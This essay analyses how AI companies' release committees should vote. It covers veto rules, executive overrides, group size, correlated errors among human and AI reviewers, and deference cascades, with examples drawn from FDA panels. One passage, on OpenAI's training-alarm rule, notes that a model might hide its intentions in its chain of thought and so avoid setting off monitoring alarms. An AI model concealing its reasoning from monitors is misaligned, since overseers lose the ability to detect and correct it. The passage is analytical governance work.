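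If everybody did this all the time, the others' approvals would carry no information and the argument would no longer hold. In the stable outcome, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, reviewers with bad evidence approve anyway about 31% of the time. The panel then releases 3.7% of unsafe models, 15 times as many as it would if its members voted honestly, and still holds 52% of safe ones. Under the two-objection rule, it releases 3.1% of unsafe models and holds 26% of safe ones, and no reviewer has a reason to vote against their own evidence.

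Adding people with vetoes increases both errors. At H = 20, a panel of three releases 2.7% of unsafe models, a panel of five releases 3.7%, and a panel of twelve releases 4.8%. The share of safe models held back also rises, from 49% to 55%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show more generally that requiring unanimity can produce high rates of both errors, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

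But the problem disappears at H = 200. The threshold is then 0.5%, so a lone warning sign is enough reason to hold the model, and reviewers should object honestly. Strategic voting does damage when members think the rule is too strict, because they compensate by objecting less. Executives who privately thought the risk was tolerable might do this if their company imposed a single-veto rule.

The economist Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997 working paper, published in a journal in 2000) replied that the model leaves out mistrials and the discussions jurors have before voting. Coughlan found general conditions under which either feature makes honest voting stable again and unanimity performs better than any other rule.

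Both features have counterparts in release decisions. A lone objection usually leads to more testing, much as a hung jury leads to a new trial, so objecting does less harm than in the simple model. Suppose the extra tests would settle the matter and the loss from the delay is a tenth of D. At H = 20, the threshold for objecting drops to about 0.5%, so the reviewer with a 0.76% worry should object.

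Discussion helps too, as long as members want roughly the same thing. If all five reviewers describe their evidence and share a 4.8% threshold, they will agree on what to do, and the formal voting rule hardly matters. But suppose one of them runs the product and thinks a 10% risk is acceptable. If another reviewer has already reported a warning sign and the product head has seen a second, reporting it would raise the group's estimate of the risk to 6.7%. The others would then hold a model that the product head would release, so the product head has a reason to keep quiet. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

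### What people did in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these ideas on groups of three or six people. Each group had to guess which of two jars it had been given, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each member privately drew a ball that pointed to the correct jar 70% of the time. The experimenters varied whether a guilty decision required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether members took a straw poll before voting.

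The theory predicts that, under unanimity and without a straw poll, people whose ball points to innocence will vote guilty 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The observed rates were about 36% and 48%. People voted against their own evidence more often in the larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted.

That shortfall makes a big difference to the group's decision because a conviction requires every member to vote guilty. If people whose ball points to guilt always vote guilty, a group of six would convict an innocent defendant 19% of the time at the predicted rate of 65%, but less than 7% of the time at 48%. In the experiment, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, the opposite of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. A later paper, *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, used larger juries and a higher standard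 of proof. It also found strategic voting, generally at lower rates than the theory predicts.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv looked more closely at discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine did a similar jar task and decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others the payoffs gave members conflicting interests. When members couldn't talk, the three rules led to clearly different decisions, in the directions theory predicts. When they could chat freely first, the differences shrank considerably and the groups did better under every rule. Members mostly told the truth about what they had drawn.

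This result is encouraging for committees that meet and talk, but the conditions made honesty unusually easy. No participant's boss was in the room, and telling the truth cost a participant a small payment at most. A manager who reports a bad test result the week before a launch could lose more.

### When one yes is enough

In the last row of the five-reviewer table, a release needs only one approval and 83% of unsafe models get through. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagined several well-meaning actors who can each take some action alone, and who each estimate whether it would do more good than harm. Every estimate contains some error. The action happens if even one actor thinks it is worthwhile, so even when nobody is reckless or greedy, the decision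 falls to the most optimistic actor, who has often made the largest error.

As a remedy, the three philosophers suggested that actors in this position give weight to what the others would decide instead of relying only on their own judgement. Suppose that five equally competent companies each have a similar model, and 10% of such models are unsafe. One company's tests come out well, and that result alone lowers the probability of harm to 4%, which is low enough to release at H = 20. If the company then learns that the other four examined the same danger and all decided to hold, the probability rises to 86%. In practice, a company rarely knows whether its rivals have decided against a release or just haven't finished their product.

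If companies can't learn each other's conclusions, they can each be stricter. To keep the chance that at least one of five companies releases an unsafe model to 30%, each would have to reduce its own chance from 30% to about 7%. This resembles Sah and Stiglitz's finding that reviewers in a parallel system should raise their standards.

Among AI companies, the curse applies when a single release is enough to cause most of the harm and nobody can reverse it. The clearest case is publishing the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Once one of five companies has done this, the caution of the other four hardly matters. The curse applies less well when each model carries a separate risk. If five companies are deciding whether to launch chatbots that might each give dangerous medical advice, one company's launch doesn't make the others' decisions irrelevant, because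 each launch adds another risk to the public.

A company with a single chain of approval usually avoids the unilateralist's curse. If several people have vetoes, the most pessimistic of them decides, which biases the company towards mistaken holds. But a company can accidentally create parallel routes to approval, for example by letting the heads of several products each approve the same model for their own customers, or by letting a team refused by one executive try another. Resubmitting a model has a similar effect. The two-objection panel releases 3.1% of unsafe models on a first attempt. If a team could present the same model four times, and the reviewers judged it afresh each time, 12% of unsafe models would eventually get through.

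### Can leadership overrule the safety panel?

An override can also turn a series arrangement into a parallel one. OpenAI's SAG only advises, so one yes from the CEO or a delegate is enough to launch a model the panel opposed.

The next table combines the five-person panel, using the two-objection rule, with an executive whose evidence is independent and as good as one reviewer's. The costs are again for the case where 10% of models are unsafe and D is 1.

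| Who can release a model | Unsafe models released | Safe models held | Cost if H = 20 | Cost if H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel alone | 3.1% | 26% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| The panel and executive together | 0.9% | 41% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Either one | 32% | 5.3% | 0.69 | 6.48 |
| The executive alone, ignoring the panel | 30% | 20% | 0.78 | 6.18 |

The bottom two rows exaggerate the problem, because a sensible executive will pay attention to the panel. After the panel says no, the probability that the model is unsafe is 29%. If the executive's own evidence looks good, that probability falls to 13%, which is still far above the 4.8% threshold at H = 20, so the executive shouldn't override the panel.

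For an override to be right, the executive would need evidence at least eight times as likely to turn up for a safe model as for an unsafe one. A single reviewer's approval is only 2.7 times as likely. The executive might have strong enough evidence if, for example, engineers fixed the problem after the panel met. Overriding could also be right if the panel's threshold was too strict. But an executive under pressure to launch could easily come to believe, wrongly, that the problem was fixed or the threshold was too strict.

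The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies with the help of seven outside experts, called on OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives.

The recommendation to OpenAI could mean two things. If the SAG's decisions to approve or stop a launch became final, OpenAI would move to the table's top row. If leadership could still stop a launch that the SAG had approved, OpenAI would move to the second row, with fewer mistaken releases and more mistaken holds. The second arrangement is better at H = 200 and slightly worse at H = 20.

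There is a serious case for keeping the override. An executive can act faster than a panel, and in some emergencies releasing a model is the safer choice, such as when it fixes a dangerous flaw in a version that millions of people already use. An override also makes it clear who is accountable. The board can fire a CEO who makes a terrible decision, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible if the decision belonged to a group whose members OpenAI doesn't name. The override also prevents deadlock, because a panel that would be blamed for a disaster but not for a needless delay has a strong incentive to keep asking for more tests.

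The reform might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because leadership appoints the SAG's chair, who can decide on the group's behalf. If the SAG's advice became binding, leadership would have more reason to choose a chair who shares its views.

Still, these arguments don't show that the person who wants to launch should be able to overrule the objection. A company could deal with deadlock by setting a deadline, after which unresolved cases would go to the board's safety committee. A CEO can also be accountable for a decision that needs someone else's consent, as when a board must approve a merger. Speed is the strongest of the three arguments, but it mostly supports a narrow exception for emergencies. In an ordinary launch, waiting a few days for a second opinion does little harm compared with a serious mistake.

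### What happens when nobody decides

In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz noted that companies can state the same rule in terms of approvals or vetoes. "Release if both reviewers approve" has the same result as "release unless either reviewer vetoes", as long as both reviewers make a decision. If one of them falls ill or runs out of time, the missing decision counts by default as a veto under the first wording and as an approval under the second.

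If each of the five reviewers in the earlier example, any of whom can veto a release, has a 20% chance of not reporting by the launch date, the error rates depend on how the company treats silence. If it treats silence as approval, it releases 1.6% of unsafe models and holds 58% of safe ones. If it treats silence as an objection, it releases 0.08% of unsafe models and holds 89% of safe ones. With the same reviewers and evidence, treating silence as approval releases about 20 times as many unsafe models.

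Defaults matter in the same way when everyone reports but the evidence is inconclusive. The launch goes ahead if the people with doubts have to prove that the model is dangerous, and waits if the people who want to launch have to prove that it is safe. Moving this burden of proof can change a decision without changing anyone's vote or opinion, as happened when NASA's managers put it on the engineers who doubted the 1986 Challenger launch.

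OpenAI's cautious default is to treat a model as over a danger threshold if it can't rule that out, as it did with Astra. After strong early test results, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" and tightened its controls, including isolated test environments and restrictions on the model's access to networks and tools. According to OpenAI's August post on pacing development, it had concluded by 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it added protections more than three weeks before it announced that the model had reached the Critical level.

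How many models get unnecessary safeguards under a default like this depends on the company's tests. If testers can show that 90% of the models below a threshold really are below it, the other 10% will get safeguards they don't need, and that share rises to half if testers can show it for only half. These safeguards could become a large burden as models improve and it gets harder to show that they are below a threshold. The default is also weaker than a veto on release, because it makes the company add safeguards but leaves the launch decision to leadership. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the default as an example of past practice and doesn't commit the company to applying it every time.

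Under the company's more specific 30-minute rule for alarms during training, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish that the alarm is false. The word "conclusively" matters because a tired engineer at 3 a.m. could let the run continue on a hunch if the alarm only had to be *probably* false. The rule still depends on staff to carry out the pause themselves.

It is also cautious only once an alarm has gone off, and until then training continues by default. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out a possible weakness in the monitoring, which partly relies on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its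 training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions there. If a model hid them well enough to avoid setting off an alarm, the 30-minute clock would never start.

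## Does a larger committee decide better?

A larger committee usually decides better if the new members make different mistakes from the old ones and do their own checking. If they rely on the same evidence as everyone else, adding members soon improves decisions very little and can even make them worse. The five reviewers in the previous section made independent mistakes, which is the most favourable case for adding people.

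### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. He assumed that a group votes by majority on a question with one right answer, that every member has the same probability of being right, and that one member's mistakes don't make another's more likely. If each member's probability of being right is above 50%, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

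For example, suppose three members are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. That rises to 68.3% with five members, 73.3% with nine and about 98% with 101.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a larger committee decides worse if its members are each right less than half the time. If five people are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right only 32% of the time. This could happen on a release committee if a model behaved well during testing and badly afterwards, because the evidence would mislead most of the people who read it.

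Release reviewers can be better at judging safe models than unsafe ones, so the theorem applies to each kind separately. With the previous section's reviewers, going from a majority vote among five reviewers to one among fifteen cuts the share of unsafe models released from 16% to 5%, and the share of safe models held back from 5.8% to 0.4%. No change of voting rule could reduce both kinds of error with the same five people.

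### What shared evidence does to the gain

Suppose each reviewer estimates how much a model would raise an amateur's chances of making a biological weapon, and the committee averages the estimates. Part of each reviewer's error is personal, perhaps because they misremember a study, and the rest is shared by all reviewers. If all reviewers are equally accurate, the correlation *r* between two reviewers' errors is the fraction of the variance (the average squared error) that comes from the shared part.

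Averaging *n* estimates divides the personal part of the variance by *n* but leaves the common part alone. The average therefore has *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times the variance of one estimate. With *m* fully independent reviewers it would have 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the committee is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent reviewers. As the number of reviewers grows, this figure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at 0.4 a committee of any size is equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent reviewers.

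| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) review the same Capabilities Report. If the testers missed a technique that gets much better performance from the model, every reader is likely to underestimate the danger. If one reviewer's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points and the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.4, the average of nine reviewers' estimates would typically be off by 6.8 points, and the average of a thousand would still be off by about 6.3.

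A second testing team would help more than extra reviewers. If two teams tested the model independently and a different reviewer read each report, the average of the two reviewers' estimates would be off by 7.1 points, nearly as good as nine reviewers reading one report. With two reviewers per report, the error would be 5.9 points, lower than any number of reviewers could achieve with a single report. These figures assume that the teams make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same test questions.

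The formula applies to averaged estimates, and votes are more complicated. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) showed that majorities keep their advantage if the average correlation between members' votes is low enough. With stronger correlation, adding voters can lower accuracy.

The biologists Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, used a mathematical model of animal groups to explain how a small group can decide more accurately than a large one. In the model, each animal follows either a cue that every member perceives identically or a cue that it samples for itself, and the group goes with the majority.

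For a release committee, the shared cue could be the Capabilities Report, and the other cue could be each reviewer's own investigation. Suppose each cue points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each reviewer is equally likely to follow either. One reviewer is then right 70% of the time. A majority vote is right 74% of the time with three reviewers and 75% with five. Accuracy falls as the committee grows further, to 72% with 21 reviewers and towards 70% with a very large number.

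In a very large committee, half the members follow the report, 35% reach the right answer through their own investigation and 15% reach the wrong one. When the report is wrong, the 35% are outvoted every time. In a committee of five, three or more members sometimes happen to investigate for themselves and get it right, so the committee can decide correctly even when the report is wrong. In this example, very large committees would approach perfect accuracy only if members followed their own investigations more than about 71% of the time.

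Kao and Couzin found that larger groups were always better in only 31% of the scenarios in their two-cue model. That figure gives equal weight to every combination of reliability and behaviour, so it isn't an estimate of how often real committees are too large. In the model, the shared cue is also counted again every time someone follows it. A committee whose members explain their reasons can do better, because someone may notice, for example, that six of eight votes for release rest on the same chart.

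Dividing a large group into subgroups can have a similar effect to shrinking it. The follow-up paper *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that such divisions lose some of the group's information, which is normally bad, but can also stop a shared cue from dominating the decision.

### Panels of AI reviewers

Correlated errors are easier to measure in AI models than in executives, because researchers can ask each model the same thousand questions. The measurements are also useful if companies use AI models to help review test results.

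In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The first five models accounted for 90% of that figure.

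The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, so their unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked.

Human panels were roughly twice as independent by Kohli's measure. But the calculation assumes that annotators are interchangeable, so it can't detect mistakes that particular people tend to share. The annotators also weren't colleagues at a company preparing for a launch.

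More capable models aren't necessarily more independent of one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two AI answers is better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from weaker models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5.

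The quality of the judges matters as well as their independence. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. They found that adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Some of that gain may come from having an odd number of judges, because the study counted ties as wrong.

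AI reviewers from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from the same developer.

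A majority vote can also overrule members who have the correct answer. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A release committee therefore has good reason to investigate a lone objection before counting votes, since the objector may be the only person who has noticed the problem.

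Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, varied the size of panels that read debates between two AI systems about unfamiliar scientific topics and decided which side was right. Panels of three to seven AI judges didn't become significantly more accurate as they grew, whether they voted or deliberated. Human groups using weighted votes improved from 46% accuracy before the debate to 65% after it. But individual people also improved, from 41% to 58%, so much of the groups' gain could have come from the debate.

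### Why members of a large committee may check less

So far, we have assumed that every member does some work before voting. But reading a long report carefully takes time, and a member of a large committee may reasonably doubt that doing so will change the decision. Members can have this doubt even if they all want the right decision and feel fully responsible for it.

Consider a committee that decides by majority, where safe and unsafe models are equally common. Members who check the evidence are right 70% of the time, and those who don't are guessing. The reasoning goes like this:

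1. A member's check matters only if the others split evenly, since otherwise that member's vote doesn't affect the outcome.
2. Even splits become rarer as the committee grows. If everyone else checks, the others split evenly 26% of the time in a committee of five, 14% in a committee of nine and 6% in a committee of fifteen.
3. Checking raises the member's own chance of being right by 20 percentage points. It therefore raises the committee's chance by 20% of those figures, or about 5.3, 2.7 and 1.2 points.
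4. The member does all the work of checking, while everyone shares the benefit. If the work feels as costly to the member as a 4-point drop in the committee's accuracy, checking is worthwhile in the committee of five but not in the larger two.

Some members of the larger committees keep checking, because when others guess, votes split evenly more often and the remaining checks matter more. The table shows where this settles if all members reason the same way.

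| Committee size | How often each member checks | Accuracy if everyone checked | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| 7 | 93% | 87% | 85% |
| 9 | 69% | 90% | 81% |
| 15 | 20% | 95% | 63% |

The committee of fifteen does worse than one person working alone. *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Mukhopadhaya, 2003) similarly shows that a larger jury can be less likely to reach the correct verdict when following the evidence takes effort.

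The decline depends on members deciding separately whether to check. If the committee of nine assigned five members to check and the other four followed their majority, it would be right 84% of the time, as often as the five would be alone. Discussion has mixed effects. Members can learn their colleagues' findings in the meeting, which makes it more tempting to skip the report but also means that each check informs more people.

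The voting rule also affects members' incentive to gather evidence. *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (Persico, 2004) showed that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. If members' evidence is poor, the other members rarely all vote for change, so under unanimity a single vote rarely affects the outcome and each member has little reason to gather evidence.

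Another possible remedy is to pay members in a way that encourages them to gather information. The economists Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada examined such payments in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* and concluded that a committee must still be small to maximise its chance of choosing correctly.

These models probably exaggerate the problem for a safety researcher whose job is to read the evidence. They may describe SAG members quite well if those members have other full-time jobs. Assigning each member a specific part of the evidence to check would help, because that member could no longer assume somebody else had checked it.

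### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Experiments with people give a more encouraging picture of groups, but only weak support for making them larger. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, the economists Blinder and Morgan (2000) had 100 people, mostly Princeton students, draw balls from a computerised urn. The urn started with equal numbers of red and blue balls and at some point changed to a 70–30 split. Participants had to guess which colour had become more common, losing a point for each extra draw after the change. They played alone and in groups of five.

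In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%, so the groups made about a third fewer mistakes, with about the same number of draws. If five people who were each right 84.3% of the time made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 97% of the time. But the members of each group all saw the same sequence of balls, like a committee reading a single report, so the extra people added no evidence. Practice may also explain part of the gain, since everyone played alone first, and the groups' lead in overall score shrank when Blinder and Morgan excluded the early rounds.

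In the second experiment, Princeton students set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. They tried to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%, while random shocks made it hard to see what was happening. Groups of five averaged 88.3 out of 100, and individuals averaged 85.3.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees versus individuals*, repeated the exercise with committees of five at the London School of Economics, and again groups did better than individuals. Majority voting explained some of the improvement, but a significant part came from members sharing information and seeing how the others voted.

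*Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) used the same simulation to test group size directly, with 252 Berkeley students in 42 sessions. Half of the sessions had groups of four and half had groups of eight. The larger groups scored 2.3 points higher. After accounting for how well the members had played alone, the gap was 1.3 points, too small to rule out chance with much confidence. It shrank to 1.0 point after also accounting for the best player in each group. A group of eight is more likely to include one very good player, so a company might get part of the benefit by choosing four members more carefully.

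The larger groups also changed interest rates slightly less often, which improved their scores because each change carried a penalty. The same patience could be harmful on a release committee that needed to react quickly to a new warning. Blinder and Morgan suggested that four and eight members might lie on either side of the best size, or be too close together to show much difference.

A company with twenty reviewers can split them into smaller groups instead of putting them all in one meeting. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then spent a minute agreeing on an answer in groups of five, then answered alone again.

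The researchers had complete data from 1,400 people in 280 groups. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 initial individual answers. Discussion seems to have caused the improvement, because people's second answers to questions they hadn't discussed were barely better than their first. A laboratory experiment with 100 people replicated the main result.

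Discussion made people within a group agree more, but it also made the groups' answers differ more from each other. Averaging the answers of several groups could therefore cancel out some of their separate mistakes. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial answers, so these results aren't evidence that a committee of five decides better than five people working separately.

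A company could copy this by having two or three small panels assess a model without seeing each other's conclusions. If all the panels read the same report, I would expect a smaller gain than Navajas and colleagues found, because panel members can't learn a test result from discussion if none of them has it.

 The gain would be larger if each panel also had its own tests.

### When to add another member

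Another member who does the work adds information if they know something the others don't or tend to make different mistakes. Five equally good reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.9 independent ones. Adding four more such reviewers raises that to 2.1. Adding one equally good reviewer whose errors are unrelated to theirs instead raises it to 2.6, even if the committee gives all six estimates equal weight. That person might be an outside tester who has run separate experiments, or a virologist on a committee of software engineers.

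A new member mostly adds delay if they read the same report as everyone else, have similar training and aren't responsible for any particular part of it. Blinder and Morgan found that groups needed no more data than individuals to reach a decision, but they didn't measure elapsed time. A company has to find a date when everyone can meet and wait for the slowest reader.

Sibert's *Central Banking by Committee* reviews research on group size and concludes that the ideal monetary policy committee may not have many more than five members. Five is a sensible starting point for a group that discusses one body of evidence. The best size was five in the shared-report example but seven in the checking example, and different assumptions about correlation or the cost of checking would change both numbers.

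The number of dangers under review also matters. Central bankers on a committee all study the same economy, but a release committee may have to assess biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement at once. If only two of its six members understand biology, it is closer to a committee of two when it assesses the biological risk.

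## When do members defer to the boss, the expert or the majority?

Committee members tend to defer when others have already given a verdict, when disagreeing could damage their careers, or when the meeting never gets round to what they alone know. All of these can end in a unanimous vote, but the voters' private beliefs differ. Members who follow earlier speakers have usually come to believe that the model is safe, while those who fear the boss approve it even though they still think it is dangerous. If the discussion stays on what everyone already knows, the whole committee can sincerely reach the wrong conclusion.

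A remedy for one cause may not address another. For example, a secret ballot protects a frightened member but can't reveal a test result that nobody mentioned.

### Following earlier speakers

Economists call it a cascade when one person after another copies earlier verdicts. The basic theory, which Abhijit Banerjee and others published in 1992, assumes that everyone is honest and reasons correctly.

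Take reviewers like those in the earlier examples, who each see a warning sign in 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe and that the release threshold is also 10%. The reviewers speak in turn, giving a verdict but not their reasons:

1. The first reviewer sees no warning sign, which lowers her estimate of the risk from 10% to 4%. She approves.
2. The second reviewer sees no warning sign either and puts the risk at 1.5%. He approves. With a warning sign he would have put it at 12.7% and objected, so the others can tell that he didn't see one.
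3. The third reviewer does see a warning sign. On its own, it would put the risk at 28%. After two approvals, her estimate is only 5.2%, so she approves against her own evidence.
4. The fourth reviewer realises that the third would have approved either way, so he learns nothing from her vote. He is in the position she was in and approves whatever he has seen, as does everyone after him.

In this way, twelve reviewers can unanimously approve a model based on evidence from only two of them. The other ten would not object even if they had all seen warning signs, which would mean the model was almost certainly unsafe.

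Cascades can also block safe models. If the first reviewer objects, the second puts the risk at 12.7% even if he has seen no warning sign himself, so he objects too, and the rest follow.

The first speaker therefore has a lot of power, which becomes a problem if that person is the boss. The table shows how well a committee of nine would do if the chair spoke first and always said the model was ready, while the others took this as an honest reading of the evidence. It also shows how well the nine could do by writing down what they had seen and holding back any model with four or more warning signs.

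| How the committee decides | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% | 20% |
| Nine speak in turn | 11% | 24% |
| Nine speak in turn, after a chair who always approves | 38% | 5% |
| Nine pool their written evidence | 3% | 9% |

With such a chair, the nine members release more unsafe models than one reviewer working alone. Members would start ignoring a chair who approved everything, but they might never notice one who was only somewhat too keen to approve models.

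Deferring to an expert can be sensible for each member and still lead the committee to the wrong decision. Suppose an expert who judges 90% of both safe and unsafe models correctly has approved a model. A colleague who has seen a warning sign should put the risk that the model is unsafe at 4.1%, and is right to defer. But if two colleagues have each seen a separate warning sign, the risk is 13.1%, and the committee should hold the model. If both defer without mentioning what they saw, nobody learns that there were two warning signs. Voting with the expert does no harm as long as members report what they saw.

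### What happened when the FDA changed its voting order

Until 2007, members of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. These committees are panels of outside experts who recommend whether the agency should approve a drug or medical device. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the transcript of a 1999 vote on the painkiller Vioxx. The first doctor the chairman called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

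Merck withdrew its drug Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of being too accommodating to drug companies. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the large number of unanimous votes added to the suspicion. Of the 38 votes in its sample, 17 were unanimous. In the summer of 2007, the FDA told committee members to vote at the same time and explain their votes afterwards. Members first voted by raising their hands and later used electronic buttons. The FDA was worried about "momentum" and feared that one member's comments could change how later voters understood the question.

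Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes that panelists cast between 1996 and 2014. Panelists were unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting. Copying could explain this gap, but so could differences between the drugs. Newham and Midjord therefore built a statistical model of how panelists vote, using the simultaneous votes to see what happens when nobody can copy.

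They estimated that around half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Only about 9% of sequential votes were copied in this way, because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or weren't one-sided enough to override it. That is about one vote per question on a standard panel of 11, but a single changed vote can make a split panel unanimous. In one of their simulations, where yes and no were equally likely to be correct beforehand, this amount of copying raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

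Sequential voting did the most damage in the simulations when members' evidence was imprecise. This is worrying for AI companies, whose committees often have to judge abilities that testers have only just learned to measure.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that copying is only part of the explanation. Chan and Markou studied transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured how widely the discussion ranged, using software that places words with similar meanings close together. After the switch, members covered more varied ground, shared speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another. The wider discussion accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Once they allowed for it, Chan and Markou could no longer distinguish the direct effect of the voting method from zero.

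In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan explains the change. People who know they will hear everyone else's vote and reasons before giving their own have less incentive to ask questions beforehand, whereas people who must all vote at once have to use the discussion to find out what their colleagues know. Those who wait to hear the others are like the reviewers in the previous section who skipped the report because somebody else would probably read it.

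The panels' recommendations also appear to have improved after the change. Of the drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 from before the change and 5 of 145 from after it were later withdrawn or discontinued by their companies because of safety or effectiveness problems. The improvement was clearer for boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious safety label. Of the drugs that went on sale without one, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received it, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

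Goizueta's article quotes Chan as saying that simultaneous decisions are "more than twice as effective", but that comparison rests on only 11 withdrawals. After adjusting for how long each drug had been on sale, Chan and Markou could rule out chance for new boxed warnings but not for withdrawals. Every panel switched at the same time, so the study has no control group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest. The results held when Chan and Markou looked only at the three years on either side of the change, which makes a slow trend a less likely explanation.

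Other evidence fits less well with simple copying. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at votes on heart and circulatory devices and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority under both voting methods. But the study left out unanimous votes, where the strongest cascades would be.

### Careers and reputations

FDA panelists don't work for the agency, but a release committee member who objects may have to keep working with the same boss. Chan and Markou suggest that disagreement may have worse consequences for people in permanent committees like these.

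Employees are usually judged by results, which makes the problem worse. In the cascade example, a warning sign on its own puts the risk at 28%, far above the 10% threshold, so a reviewer who sees one is right to object. But if the company releases the model anyway, nothing goes wrong 72% of the time and the reviewer looks like an alarmist. If the company holds the model, nobody may learn who was right. A boss who judges reviewers by results will therefore think poorly of most justified objections.

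Members may also hide disagreement to protect the committee's reputation. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), the economists Bauke Visser and Otto Swank modelled members who want outsiders to think them well informed. Well-informed people looking at the same question should usually agree, so a public split suggests that some members are poorly informed. Members therefore argue in private and show a united front. In the model, concern for reputation also makes the less conventional decision more attractive, because taking it suggests that the members had strong evidence. At a company where launches are routine, this motive could therefore favour a hold.

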